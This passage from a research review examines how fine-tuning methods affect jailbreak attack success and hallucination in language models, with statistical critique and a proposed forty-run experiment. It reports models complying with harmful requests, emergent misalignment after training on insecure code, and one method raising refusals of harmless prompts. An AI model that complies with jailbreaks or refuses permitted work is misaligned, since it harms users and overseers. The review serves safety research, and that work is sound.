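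DPO has a similar term, but its average ASR on GSM8K was slightly above SFT's. Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesise that ORPO's supervised term anchors the model. Running ORPO with rejected answers that are wrong but not unsafe would show how much of the benefit comes from the objective.

The KL formula has the wrong sign for a penalty. Training minimises the loss, so subtracting the KL divergence rewards the model for moving away from the reference. This is probably a misprint, since these models showed little drift in personality tests. With λ = 0.001, the sign may hardly matter, because a divergence of 1 would change the loss by only 0.001. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about the effect of a strong KL penalty.

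Vennemeyer and colleagues ran three versions of TruthfulQA but did not measure hallucination more generally. Scores stayed roughly stable as training continued under most of the objectives. If the attack success rate rose as steeply under SFT and DPO as they report, it rose without a matching loss of truthfulness, at least on questions about common misconceptions.

They also tested how often the models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Endorsement rose about as much under inoculation prompting as under SFT. It didn't rise measurably under KL regularisation, even though KL had the highest average ASR on GSM8K. So the objective can change how two safety measures relate, even when the model and most of the data stay the same.

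The study also has some direct evidence on whether the model or the training recipe matters more. Across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, results clustered by model at 25,000 tokens but had begun to cluster by objective by 400,000 tokens.

### Smaller steps and averaged weights

Kim and colleagues kept the ordinary supervised objective and changed the optimiser's settings. They argue that poorly chosen settings, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, cause much of the safety loss after fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, the set of ordinary instructions that Bach and colleagues also used, and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps. They trained for longer with the gentler settings to compensate for slower learning.

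The best combination of settings cut ASR on 520 direct harmful requests from 16.0% to 4.6%, while the score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, another instruction dataset, ASR fell from 18.5% to 8.1% and the instruction score fell slightly. The choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings, since two samples from a third dataset, ORCA, left ASR at 0% and 0.2%. These ASR figures come from a search for refusal phrases, so they may be too high.

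Their second remedy is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights. After each training step, the average becomes

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights.

Exponential moving average (EMA) cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 2.7% after fine-tuning on Dolly and 3.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Kim and colleagues then tested the Dolly models on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get past refusals, and on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o judged the truthfulness of the answers. Few other studies report both a jailbreak ASR and a truthfulness score for the same fine-tuned models under several training methods.

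| Method | Llama-2-7B: ASR, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-3B: ASR, TruthfulQA | Phi-3: ASR, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.5%, 32.6 | 83.1%, 32.5 | 80.0%, 37.3 |
| Best settings | 48.9%, 37.2 | 66.7%, 42.6 | 65.7%, 40.6 |
| A-GEM | 43.9%, 34.4 | 54.5%, 41.6 | 49.5%, 45.2 |
| EMA | 37.3%, 49.4 | 70.6%, 65.6 | 49.4%, 62.2 |

A-GEM is a method from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones. It prevents any training step that would raise the loss on a stored set of safety examples, so it restricts the direction of weight updates rather than making all updates smaller.

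Every alternative lowered attack success rate (ASR) and raised TruthfulQA scores on all three models. On Llama, LoRA (44.4% ASR, 42.8 TruthfulQA) and gradient clipping (50.0% and 37.3), which caps the size of each step, did the same. Jailbreak vulnerability and hallucination fell together under these recipes.

The relative size of the two improvements differed greatly between methods, though. On Phi, A-GEM and EMA both cut ASR by about 31 points, but TruthfulQA rose by 8 points with A-GEM and 25 with EMA. On Qwen, A-GEM cut ASR more than twice as much as EMA did, while EMA raised TruthfulQA more than three times as much (our calculation). A-GEM, which blocks steps that harm refusals, mainly protected refusals. EMA protected truthfulness too, as we would expect if it limits weight changes in general. These differences would be hard to explain if a single internal quantity caused both failures.

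A-GEM also lowered the score on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, from 80.5% to 67.6% on Llama, while the score with EMA was 80.0%. Some of A-GEM's reduction in attack success rate may therefore come from the model refusing more often in general.

Kim and colleagues give no TruthfulQA score for the models before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much truthfulness the ordinary runs lost, or whether EMA restored it or added to it. Their judge scored each answer for correctness and completeness, so an answer could lose points just for being shorter. The remaining ASRs, between 37% and 71%, are much too high to support the idea that good settings largely solve the safety problem. The settings protect refusals of plain harmful requests far better than refusals of jailbreak prompts.

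The EMA formula doesn't explain the results either. The paper gives η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Even at 0.25, the original weights make up only 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, of the average after five steps, and a pass through Dolly takes hundreds. If the program instead copies the average back into the model after every step, the formula reduces to

new weights = old weights − (1 − η) × ordinary step,

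which just lowers the learning rate by a quarter (own algebra). It is hard to see how that could cut ASR from 16.0% to 2.7%. The code may keep a larger share of the original weights than the formula implies.

Kim and colleagues also ran a simpler test that is easier to interpret. They mixed the fine-tuned model's weights with the original ones. An equal mix, which exactly halves the total change in the weights, apparently brought ASR below 3% and kept usefulness fairly steady. They don't report TruthfulQA scores for these mixtures. Measuring TruthfulQA and ASR across a series of mixtures would show directly whether hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability shrink at the same rate.

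### Removing the part of a step that conflicts with safety

Gradient surgery changes the direction of each step. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) apply it to fine-tuning services, where a customer's data may contain harmful examples. Let g be the gradient of the customer's task and h the gradient of an alignment loss, measured on about 100 harmful prompts. If g · h is negative, they replace g with

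g′ = g − (g · h / |h|²) h,

which is perpendicular to h. They then add h itself, so the method combines blocking with a safety signal.

The data determine how often the surgery has anything to remove. Yi and colleagues report a cosine of 0.02 between the task and safety gradients when the customer's data are harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples are harmful and −0.16 when all of them are. Even at −0.16, only about 2.6% of the task gradient's squared length lies along the safety gradient (own arithmetic). Removing so little should barely reduce task performance, and in practice the reduction was small.

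They trained Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly of sentiment classification. With 20% harmful examples, the trained models produced these results on 1,000 harmful prompts, as judged by Llama Guard 3:

| Training | Harmful replies | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| Surgery, with safety answers as the alignment loss | 11.7% | 93.7% |
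| Surgery, with a KL penalty as the alignment loss | 4.4% | 93.5% |

In the last version, the alignment loss is the KL divergence between the original and new models' output probabilities on the harmful prompts. Yi and colleagues don't report results for this penalty without surgery, so their table doesn't show how much surgery adds to it. But the penalty clearly works well with little safety data. With 10 safety prompts, surgery gave 4.6% harmful replies with the KL penalty and 31.5% with ordinary safety answers.

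A KL penalty should also make surgery act on harmless data. The penalty and its gradient both start at zero. After a small step −s g, the penalty's gradient is about −s F g, where F is the sensitivity matrix from the previous section, measured on the harmful prompts. Its dot product with g is then −s gᵀFg, which is never positive (own algebra). If the next batch has a similar gradient, the penalty opposes further movement that changes the model's replies to harmful prompts, even when the training examples are harmless.

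Other papers report more widespread conflict, even with harmless data. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the safety and task gradients mostly point in opposing directions, even for maths and code. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also reports conflict in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, and its method randomly chooses which of the two gradients to correct so that it doesn't always favour the same objective. The results may differ because the sentiment task used by Yi and colleagues interferes less with refusals. An average cosine of 0.02 could also include many steps where the cosine was negative.

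Some methods define the safety direction without any safety examples, as the difference between the weights of an aligned model and those of its base model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* explains that Safe LoRA replaces a weight update with its projection onto that difference when the two are too far apart. *AsFT* starts from a related observation, that changes along this direction preserve safety while changes perpendicular to it quickly degrade it. On Llama-2, Safe LoRA mostly didn't protect truthfulness, even though the difference between the two models also contains everything else the developers taught after pretraining, such as following instructions.

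Yi and colleagues didn't measure hallucination. In the toy model, blocking y reduces false answers only from +10 to +8, and surgery may have a similarly small effect in practice. The closest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose refusal-subspace projection kept the attack success rate low and slightly improved multiple-choice truthfulness.

### Learning new facts without losing old ones

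Research on hallucination has developed its own regularisers, mostly without testing refusals. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns to stay close to an earlier copy of itself. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for one pass on facts it already knew, froze a copy as the teacher, and then continued on the mixture of known and unknown facts with the loss

task loss + λ KL(teacher ‖ model), with λ = 1.

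Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on held-out facts from about 15 points to about 2. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, ending less than 1.5 points behind ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but it did so by preventing the model from learning more than 1% of the new ones.

Both remedies also worked when the training data was ordinary instructions. After 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on held-out facts had fallen 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. On a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, self-distillation scored slightly higher than ordinary fine-tuning and attention-only training scored slightly lower.

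Constraining the weights directly worked poorly. Kaplan and colleagues tried penalising the squared distance from an earlier copy, penalising changes to weights that seemed important for known facts, ordinary weight decay, and LoRA. Final accuracy on the held-out facts was between 78% and 84% with these methods, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Kim and colleagues found something similar for refusals: a squared-distance penalty lowered ASR only from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and not at all on Alpaca. But LoRA, which did little to preserve known facts, improved TruthfulQA scores in Kim and colleagues' tests, so a regulariser's apparent effect on hallucination can depend on the measure.

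To find out why models forget old facts, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model facts about invented places. Some had names that recombined parts of real ones, and others had random identifiers. After training on a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the random identifiers. With 10,000 facts and four levels of resemblance, accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. The loss was larger the more similar the model's internal representations of the new and real names were before this training.

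They explain this with a simple model of memory. Learning that a new place is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for an old place by about

learning rate × answer term × ρ,

where ρ is the overlap between the model's internal representations of the two places. The answer term measures how strongly the update favours "Greece" over the model's current prediction. If ρ is near zero, the old fact survives, whatever the new answer is. The overlap exists before fine-tuning and so belongs to the model, but the choice of new facts determines whether it does any damage.

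This explanation gives no reason to expect weaker refusals, since a harmful request shares little with the name of an invented town and the overlap should be small. If ASR rose in such a run, practice at answering every question would be a more likely cause. Training on random identifiers gave the model just as much of that practice but barely affected its accuracy on known facts, which is evidence that readiness to answer doesn't cause this kind of hallucination. However, accuracy on known facts doesn't show whether the model also began to fabricate answers to unanswerable questions.

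The mix of training data can partly act as a regulariser. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented biographies. When every example of one attribute, such as a person's university, was new to the model, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Even a small amount of new information seriously harmed accuracy if the data contained no known examples of the same attribute. Adding a few known facts near the end of training substantially reduced the errors.

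Dang and colleagues also found that learning unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question, and that learning known facts restored it. This supports the part of Jin and colleagues' account that links misdirected attention to factual errors. It doesn't support the rest, because the experiments tested factual questions and reasoning rather than harmful requests.

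### Which prompts the penalty covers

KL regularisation appears to work very well in two of these studies and not at all in another. Much of the difference may come from which prompts the researchers used to compute the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues used factual questions and protected the model's factual knowledge, while Yi and colleagues used harmful prompts and protected its refusals. Vennemeyer and colleagues appear to have applied a far weaker penalty to the task's own prompts. That may not protect refusals, because a model can keep its old way of solving maths problems while changing how it replies to a jailbreak.

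A KL penalty can therefore protect one behaviour and leave the other free to change. Kaplan and colleagues and Yi and colleagues each tested only one of the two behaviours, so the size of any spillover is unknown. Results that include both measures suggest that the training recipe, more than the model, influences how closely the two failures move together. Kim's three models all improved on both measures under every method, but which measure improved more depended largely on the method.

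In the table below, Kim and colleagues' figures are for Llama-2-7B, and Vennemeyer and colleagues' figures are GSM8K averages. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary fine-tuning to the result with the alternative.

| Training choice | Jailbreak or harmful-request measure | Hallucination measure | Both in one run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better optimiser settings (Kim and colleagues) | WildJailbreak ASR 57.5% → 48.9% | TruthfulQA 32.6 → 37.2 | Yes |
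| Weight averaging (Kim and colleagues) | WildJailbreak ASR 57.5% → 37.3% | TruthfulQA 32.6 → 49.4 | Yes |
| LoRA instead of all weights (Kim and colleagues) | WildJailbreak ASR 57.5% → 44.4% | TruthfulQA 32.6 → 42.8 | Yes |
| A-GEM with safety examples (Kim and colleagues) | WildJailbreak ASR 57.5% → 43.9% | TruthfulQA 32.6 → 34.4 | Yes |
| ORPO with unsafe rejected answers (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Average ASR 8.5% → 6.8% | TruthfulQA roughly stable | Yes |
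| Inoculation prompting (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Average ASR 8.5% → 10.1% | TruthfulQA roughly stable | Yes |
| Very weak KL penalty (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Average ASR 8.5% → 11.5% | TruthfulQA roughly stable | Yes |
| Surgery plus KL penalty on harmful prompts (Yi and colleagues) | Harmful replies 54.1% → 4.4% | Not measured | No |
| KL penalty on factual questions (Kaplan and colleagues) | Not measured | Loss of known facts 15 → 2 points | No |
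| Attention layers only, on Alpaca (Kaplan and colleagues) | Not measured | Loss of known facts 7.4 → 0.9 points | No |
| Known facts late in training (Dang and colleagues) | Not measured | Fewer errors on known facts | No |

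## What short runs can show, and an experiment that would settle more

Fine-tuning a model many times and testing every copy is expensive, so researchers often run each setting once, stop early or test with a few dozen prompts. These shortcuts can make hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability look linked when they aren't, or hide a real link.

### Two unrelated curves that correlate at 0.98

Suppose two unrelated losses fall as e^(−t/20) and e^(−t/40), where t is the number of training steps. The first loses 63% of its value every 20 steps, and the second does so every 40. The run lasts 80 steps, as in the prompt-optimisation runs of Jin and colleagues.

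The average of e^(−t/τ) between 0 and T is (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ)). With T = 80, this gives everything the correlation needs (own arithmetic):

| Quantity | Average over 80 steps |
|---|---|
| First loss | 0.2454 |
| Second loss | 0.4323 |
| First loss squared | 0.1250 |
| Second loss squared | 0.2454 |
| Product of the two losses | 0.1663 |

The covariance is 0.1663 − 0.2454 × 0.4323 = 0.0602. The variances are 0.1250 − 0.2454² = 0.0647 and 0.2454 − 0.4323² = 0.0585. The correlation is therefore

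0.0602 / √(0.0647 × 0.0585) ≈ 0.98.

A common remedy is differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous checkpoint. If both curves are straight lines plus noise, differencing turns each line into a constant, and only fluctuations that coincide can produce a correlation. But differencing fails on the two losses above. An exponential curve changes at every step by a fixed fraction of its current value, so the differenced curve is the same curve rescaled, and the correlation between the two losses is still 0.98 (own algebra). Differencing also doubles the variance of any measurement error.

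Repeating the run with several random seeds works better. The seed sets arbitrary details such as the order of the training examples. At each checkpoint, researchers can subtract the average over all seeds from each run's hallucination and jailbreak scores, then correlate what remains. This removes the shared trend, whatever its shape, and tests whether runs that hallucinate more than average are also easier to jailbreak.

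Even then, a copy that learns faster will be ahead of the others on every curve. We can check for this by also measuring an unrelated loss, such as the loss on a set of weather reports. If the deviations in false answers and in attack success rate (ASR) correlate at 0.6, but each also correlates at 0.6 with the deviations in the weather loss, we have no reason to believe the two failures are specially linked.

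Saving more checkpoints doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model. For two series without a trend, a standard approximation puts the number of independent observations at

n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab),

where n is the number of checkpoints, and a and b are the correlations of each series with itself one checkpoint earlier. If both are 0.95, then 80 checkpoints carry about as much information as 4 independent runs (own arithmetic). A significance test that treats them as 80 samples will produce a tiny p-value from almost no evidence.

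### Noise from prompts and seeds

An ASR measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. At a true rate of 10%, this is 4.2 points with 50 prompts and 1.7 points with 300. A model with a true ASR of 10% will therefore often score anywhere from 2% to 18% on 50 prompts. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 prompts per checkpoint if each checkpoint got different prompts (own arithmetic), and fewer if they all got the same ones.

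Measurement noise can also hide a link. If the two failures are perfectly correlated across seeds, and each varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, an error of 4.2 points in each measurement lowers the expected correlation to about 0.33. An error of 1.7 points lowers it to about 0.75 (own arithmetic).

Having few runs also makes the estimated correlation uncertain. For a correlation r from n independent runs, statisticians calculate the uncertainty by converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.7 and n = 10, z is 0.867 and its standard error is 0.378. The 95% interval for z is 0.127 to 1.608, which converts back to correlations from 0.13 to 0.92. A correlation of 0.7 across ten runs is therefore compatible with either a very weak relation or a very strong one.

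A very strong correlation takes fewer runs to detect. Domingues and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 across eight models, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.74 to 0.99 (own calculation, treating the models as independent). The main objection to that result is that hallucination correlates equally strongly with discrimination.

A study of emergent misalignment shows how much the number of test questions matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores on individual questions resemble those of its pretrained model. The average correlation was about 0.3 on each of three question sets. It was significant at the 1% level for none of 16 fine-tuned models on the set of 24 questions, but for six of seven on a set of 320. With 24 questions, a correlation must exceed about 0.52 to be significant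 at that level (own arithmetic), so a correlation of about 0.3 was unlikely to be detected on the smaller set.

They also looked for training schedules that left a model better aligned at the same or a lower training loss. The largest such advantage of one run over another shrank steadily as they added evaluation questions. Picking the largest of several noisy differences exaggerates the gap, so a researcher who used fewer questions might have reported finding a safer schedule.

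In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how unstable safety scores are after fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of risk, and used a judge model to count how many the checkpoint fulfilled.

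In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap comes from the random choice of words in the replies. But scores also differed between seeds at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, so that difference must come from the seed.

Five tests of the same fine-tuned model also gave different scores, usually with a wider spread than for the original model. In one example, the same model rebuked the user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another.

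The large effects were consistent despite this variation, with every combination of model and data becoming substantially more harmful than the starting model, whatever the seed. (The paper calls the starting models instruction-tuned, but its links point to the versions without instruction tuning, so the rises may not match those of a model with full safety training.) But a spread of 9 points between seeds makes it risky to rank two training methods whose ASRs differ by one or two points in single runs.

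Fraser and colleagues also ran a control that any study of false training data should copy. They trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. Harmfulness rose far less than after training on the human-written answers, and with Dolly it fell slightly after the first pass. Fine-tuning by itself therefore did little damage, and most of the harm came from something new in the answers. That could be the answers' style as easily as their content, so a study comparing false and true training answers needs to match them in style.

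### How long is long enough?

How much training 80 steps provides depends on the batch size. Schreiber and Goldstein trained for 43 steps in their insecure-code runs, but each step used 128 examples, so training covered all 5,400. Fraser and colleagues used 64 examples per step, so one pass through Dolly takes about 229 steps (own arithmetic). Eighty steps would have covered about a third of that pass.

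Early measurements can miss a failure that develops late. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before alignment fell significantly. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed close to its counterpart trained on secure code until step 8, then deteriorated sharply.

In the base version of the same model, the length of a run can reverse the conclusion about whether the two failures rise together. With one seed, truthfulness began to decline soon after step 3, but alignment didn't decline significantly until after step 36. Someone who stopped at step 20 would have reported that one failure rose without the other, though both had worsened by the end of the run. With the other seed, truthfulness didn't decline until step 20, so the model and data alone don't determine when the decline starts.

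These onsets depend on the test as well as the model. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if it shows no statistically significant deterioration, and a larger test might have detected the change earlier. Their checkpoints were also about five steps, or an eighth of the run, apart.

The curvature argument of Springer and colleagues gives one reason to expect delayed damage, since training may bend towards the weights that matter for refusal only after it has started. Even if damage grew only with the square of training time, a measurement one tenth of the way through would show 1% of the final damage (own arithmetic). Vennemeyer and colleagues, who compared six objectives, also found that attack success rates separated only at the larger training budgets.

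Stopping early can also exaggerate the harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* followed four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters through five passes over ordinary data. Harmful replies generally became more common during the first two passes and less common after that. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended with roughly the harmfulness they started with. Accuracy on the training task was usually highest after the last pass, so a developer would probably deploy the final checkpoint rather than the most harmful one.

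Fraser and colleagues saw no such recovery in their models, possibly because their judge counted fulfilled requests, whereas the later study mainly used Llama Guard to count harmful content. When the later study applied both judges to Llama-3.2-1B, the results often moved in opposite directions, with fulfilment rising between the first and fifth passes while harmful content fell.

Long runs create their own measurement problem because the model may stop answering properly. After fine-tuning on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B replied to many safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. Measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% before training to 48.7% at the most accurate checkpoint. The same breakdown could also produce false answers to factual questions, and hallucination and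 jailbreak vulnerability would then appear to rise together.

Logarithmic spacing can catch both early and late changes with few checkpoints. Saving the model after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and again at step 1,000, takes only 11. Checkpoints every 100 steps would miss an early change like the jump in hallucination that Park and colleagues saw at step 2. But the last logarithmic checkpoints are far apart, so they locate a late onset only to within a factor of two. LoRA matrices are small enough to save far more often, so researchers can test the extra copies if something changes between two planned checkpoints.

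The length of training should depend on how quickly the model learns the task. One workable rule is to use a pilot run to find when performance on held-out task examples stops improving, then train for at least twice as long. The main comparison would use the checkpoint a developer would choose, normally the one with the best held-out score, and later checkpoints would show what further training does. A constant learning rate after a short warm-up also helps, because many training programs lower the rate gradually towards the planned end, so step 80 of a 1,000-step run isn't equivalent to the end of an 80-step run.

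### A forty-run experiment

Much of the disagreement comes from training data that vary in several ways at once. A better experiment would vary falsehood and harm separately, in one model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. (The design and its numbers are our own.)

| Data set | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Ordinary questions | Accurate |
| False but harmless | The same ordinary questions | Fluent and wrong |
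| Harmful but accurate | Requests the model should refuse | Accurate help |
| Both | The same harmful requests | Fluent help that is wrong |

The starting model would write accurate answers to ordinary questions, and editors would make the false versions by changing only the facts, which would keep length, tone and confidence nearly constant. The harmful sets should come from existing public collections of low-severity requests, and the researchers should keep the trained weights private.

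Invented results show why all four sets are necessary. Suppose that false data affect almost nothing except factual errors, and harmful data almost nothing except ASR:

| Data set | Factual errors | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 20% | 10% |
| False but harmless | 50% | 12% |
| Harmful but accurate | 22% | 55% |
| Both | 52% | 57% |

Across all four rows, the two failures are hardly related, with a correlation of 0.11 (own arithmetic). A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that they rise together, while one who compared only the middle rows might infer a trade-off.

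The experiment would train on each data set with two objectives, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and the same objective with a KL penalty. Both would use the same examples in the same format, which avoids the unmatched data of preference methods. The penalty should apply to ordinary instructions, excluding factual quizzes and harmful requests, so that it doesn't directly protect either behaviour. A pilot would find a penalty strength high enough to have an effect. The two objectives should be compared at equal task loss as well as at equal steps, because the penalty may slow learning and Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly rises as training loss falls.

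Four data sets, two objectives and five seeds make 40 runs. With 6,400 examples and 32 per step, five passes take 1,000 steps. At the 11 planned checkpoints, and once before training, the researchers would measure:

- **Factual errors among attempted answers.** The questions would include 300 that the model answered correctly before training and 300 that it didn't. None would concern facts from the training data.
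- **Abstention**, on those questions and on 300 unanswerable ones. If a model goes from 60 right and 30 wrong answers per 100 questions to 50 right and 10 wrong, its accuracy falls, but the share of its attempted answers that are false drops from 33% to 17%.
- **ASR on two benchmarks**, such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT, with 300 prompts from each, the same attacks throughout and one attempt per prompt. The attacks should succeed perhaps 30% of the time before training, so that the rate has room to move both ways.
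- **Refusal of harmless requests**, with the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, to detect a model that has become safer only by refusing everything.
- **Coherence.** Incoherent replies get their own category and never count as successful attacks. Human readers would check a sample of the judge's labels.
- **Gradient cosines in weight space**, between the loss for false answers and the loss for harmful ones, with a harmless text of similar style as the control.

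With LoRA, the researchers should compute the cosine from the gradients for the full weight matrices, because one of LoRA's two added matrices usually starts at zero, which makes the gradient for the other one zero at the first step (own algebra). The researchers should also take a small step down one gradient and check that the other loss changes as predicted.

This amounts to about 770,000 replies (own arithmetic). That is feasible, since Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated more than a million. The fine-tuning is well within reach too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* covered 80 combinations of model, data and LoRA settings, each trained for five passes on a single graphics processor.

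### What each result would mean

The most informative comparisons test whether training on examples of one failure changes the other. One compares ASR after training on harmless falsehoods with ASR after training on accurate answers to the same questions. The other compares factual errors after training on accurate harmful help with factual errors after training on the benign set.

| Result | Position it would favour |
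|---|---|
| Harmless falsehoods raise ASR and accurate harmful help raises factual errors, while the control loss barely moves | Shared cause |
| Abstention falls as ASR rises, but errors on previously known facts don't change | Shared cause, in the form of readiness to answer |
| Harmless falsehoods lower ASR and accurate harmful help lowers factual errors | Trade-off |
| Each kind of data raises only its own failure | Relation depends on the data |
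| The crossover effects change sign with the objective or the length of training, consistently across seeds | Relation depends on the objective or on length |
| Every data set raises both failures about equally, and coherence falls | None, because general damage explains it |
| The two ASR benchmarks move in opposite directions | None, until readers have checked the judges |

The first comparison would also help explain why Tang and colleagues found weaker refusals after training on hallucination data than after training on sycophancy data. If harmless falsehoods in matched data left ASR unchanged, falsehood alone probably didn't cause that difference.

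Five seeds give useful precision for the main effects. Among five results with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest and lowest typically differ by about 9, which matches the largest gap that Fraser and colleagues report. With that much variation, comparing the 20 runs on false data with the 20 on accurate data would measure the effect on ASR to within about 2.6 points. The margin would be about 5 points for the difference in that effect between the two objectives (own arithmetic). If the researchers declared in advance that effects smaller than 5 points in either direction are too small to matter, a main effect whose interval lies entirely within that range would count as evidence that there is no important link, rather than just a failure to find one.

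The correlation across seeds within each combination of data and objective would be less precise. With the eight group averages subtracted, 40 runs aren't enough to distinguish a correlation below about 0.34 from zero (own arithmetic). The experiment would detect a strong shared process, but detecting a weak one would take more seeds.

Gradient cosines would help explain the results but couldn't replace them. If the cosine between the false-answer and harmful-answer losses starts well above the control and stays there, and both failures rise in the crossover comparisons, that would be the strongest support yet for a common optimisation process. If the cosine is high but the crossover effects are zero, the initial cosine isn't useful for forecasting. If the harmless control text gives an equally high cosine, the gradients probably reflect a general tendency to answer fluently.

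### Larger models, other training and determined attackers

Forty runs on one small model would not show whether the result holds for larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment after training on insecure code increased with model size (correlation 0.67). The smallest models showed almost none, and only models with more than 200 billion parameters developed it consistently with both seeds. After training on reckless medical advice, size correlated with loss of alignment at 0.90 and with loss of truthfulness at 0.72. An 8-billion-parameter model might therefore show no crossover effect where a much larger one would.

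Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and susceptibility in their eight models. This is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation, which depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters, because none of the eight was that large. The two most recently released models were the least susceptible. How developers train and build their models may matter as much as size. If so, no simple correction could turn a result for one 8-billion-parameter model into a prediction for the next generation.

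The effects of a safety repair can also vary between models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a safety patch for fine-tuned models that was developed on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. On fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the patch raised the safety score by an average of 1.3 points and general capability by 1.6. On versions of Qwen3.5-27B, it raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered general capability by 2.5. Model size may not explain the difference, since the two models also come from different families and each average covers only four fine-tuned versions.

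Small models may be harder to measure. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, the two judges agreed more on larger models. The researchers suggest that smaller models write less coherent replies, which are harder to judge consistently. Some of the noise in an 8-billion-parameter experiment could therefore disappear with a larger model.

Outside researchers who fine-tune a model through a company's own service can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of any safeguards the company adds. Fraser and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, harmful compliance rose in both open models but fell in GPT-4o-mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during training or when the model answers.

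The proposed runs also cover only supervised fine-tuning, with and without a penalty. Preference training and reinforcement learning reward whole answers that the model writes itself, and may change abstention and refusal differently. A separate experiment could test these methods with the same four-way division of data, using rewards for false or harmful answers in place of examples.

A model that resists fixed attack prompts may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who studies its replies and adjusts the next attempt. Tang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to such attacks, and Schreiber and Goldstein's tests show that the concern is realistic. They stopped training two models before misalignment appeared on ordinary prompts, then tried to bring it out with adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 performed about the same as its version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B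 behaved much like its fully trained, misaligned version. Two fine-tuned models with the same ASR on a fixed benchmark could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to break.
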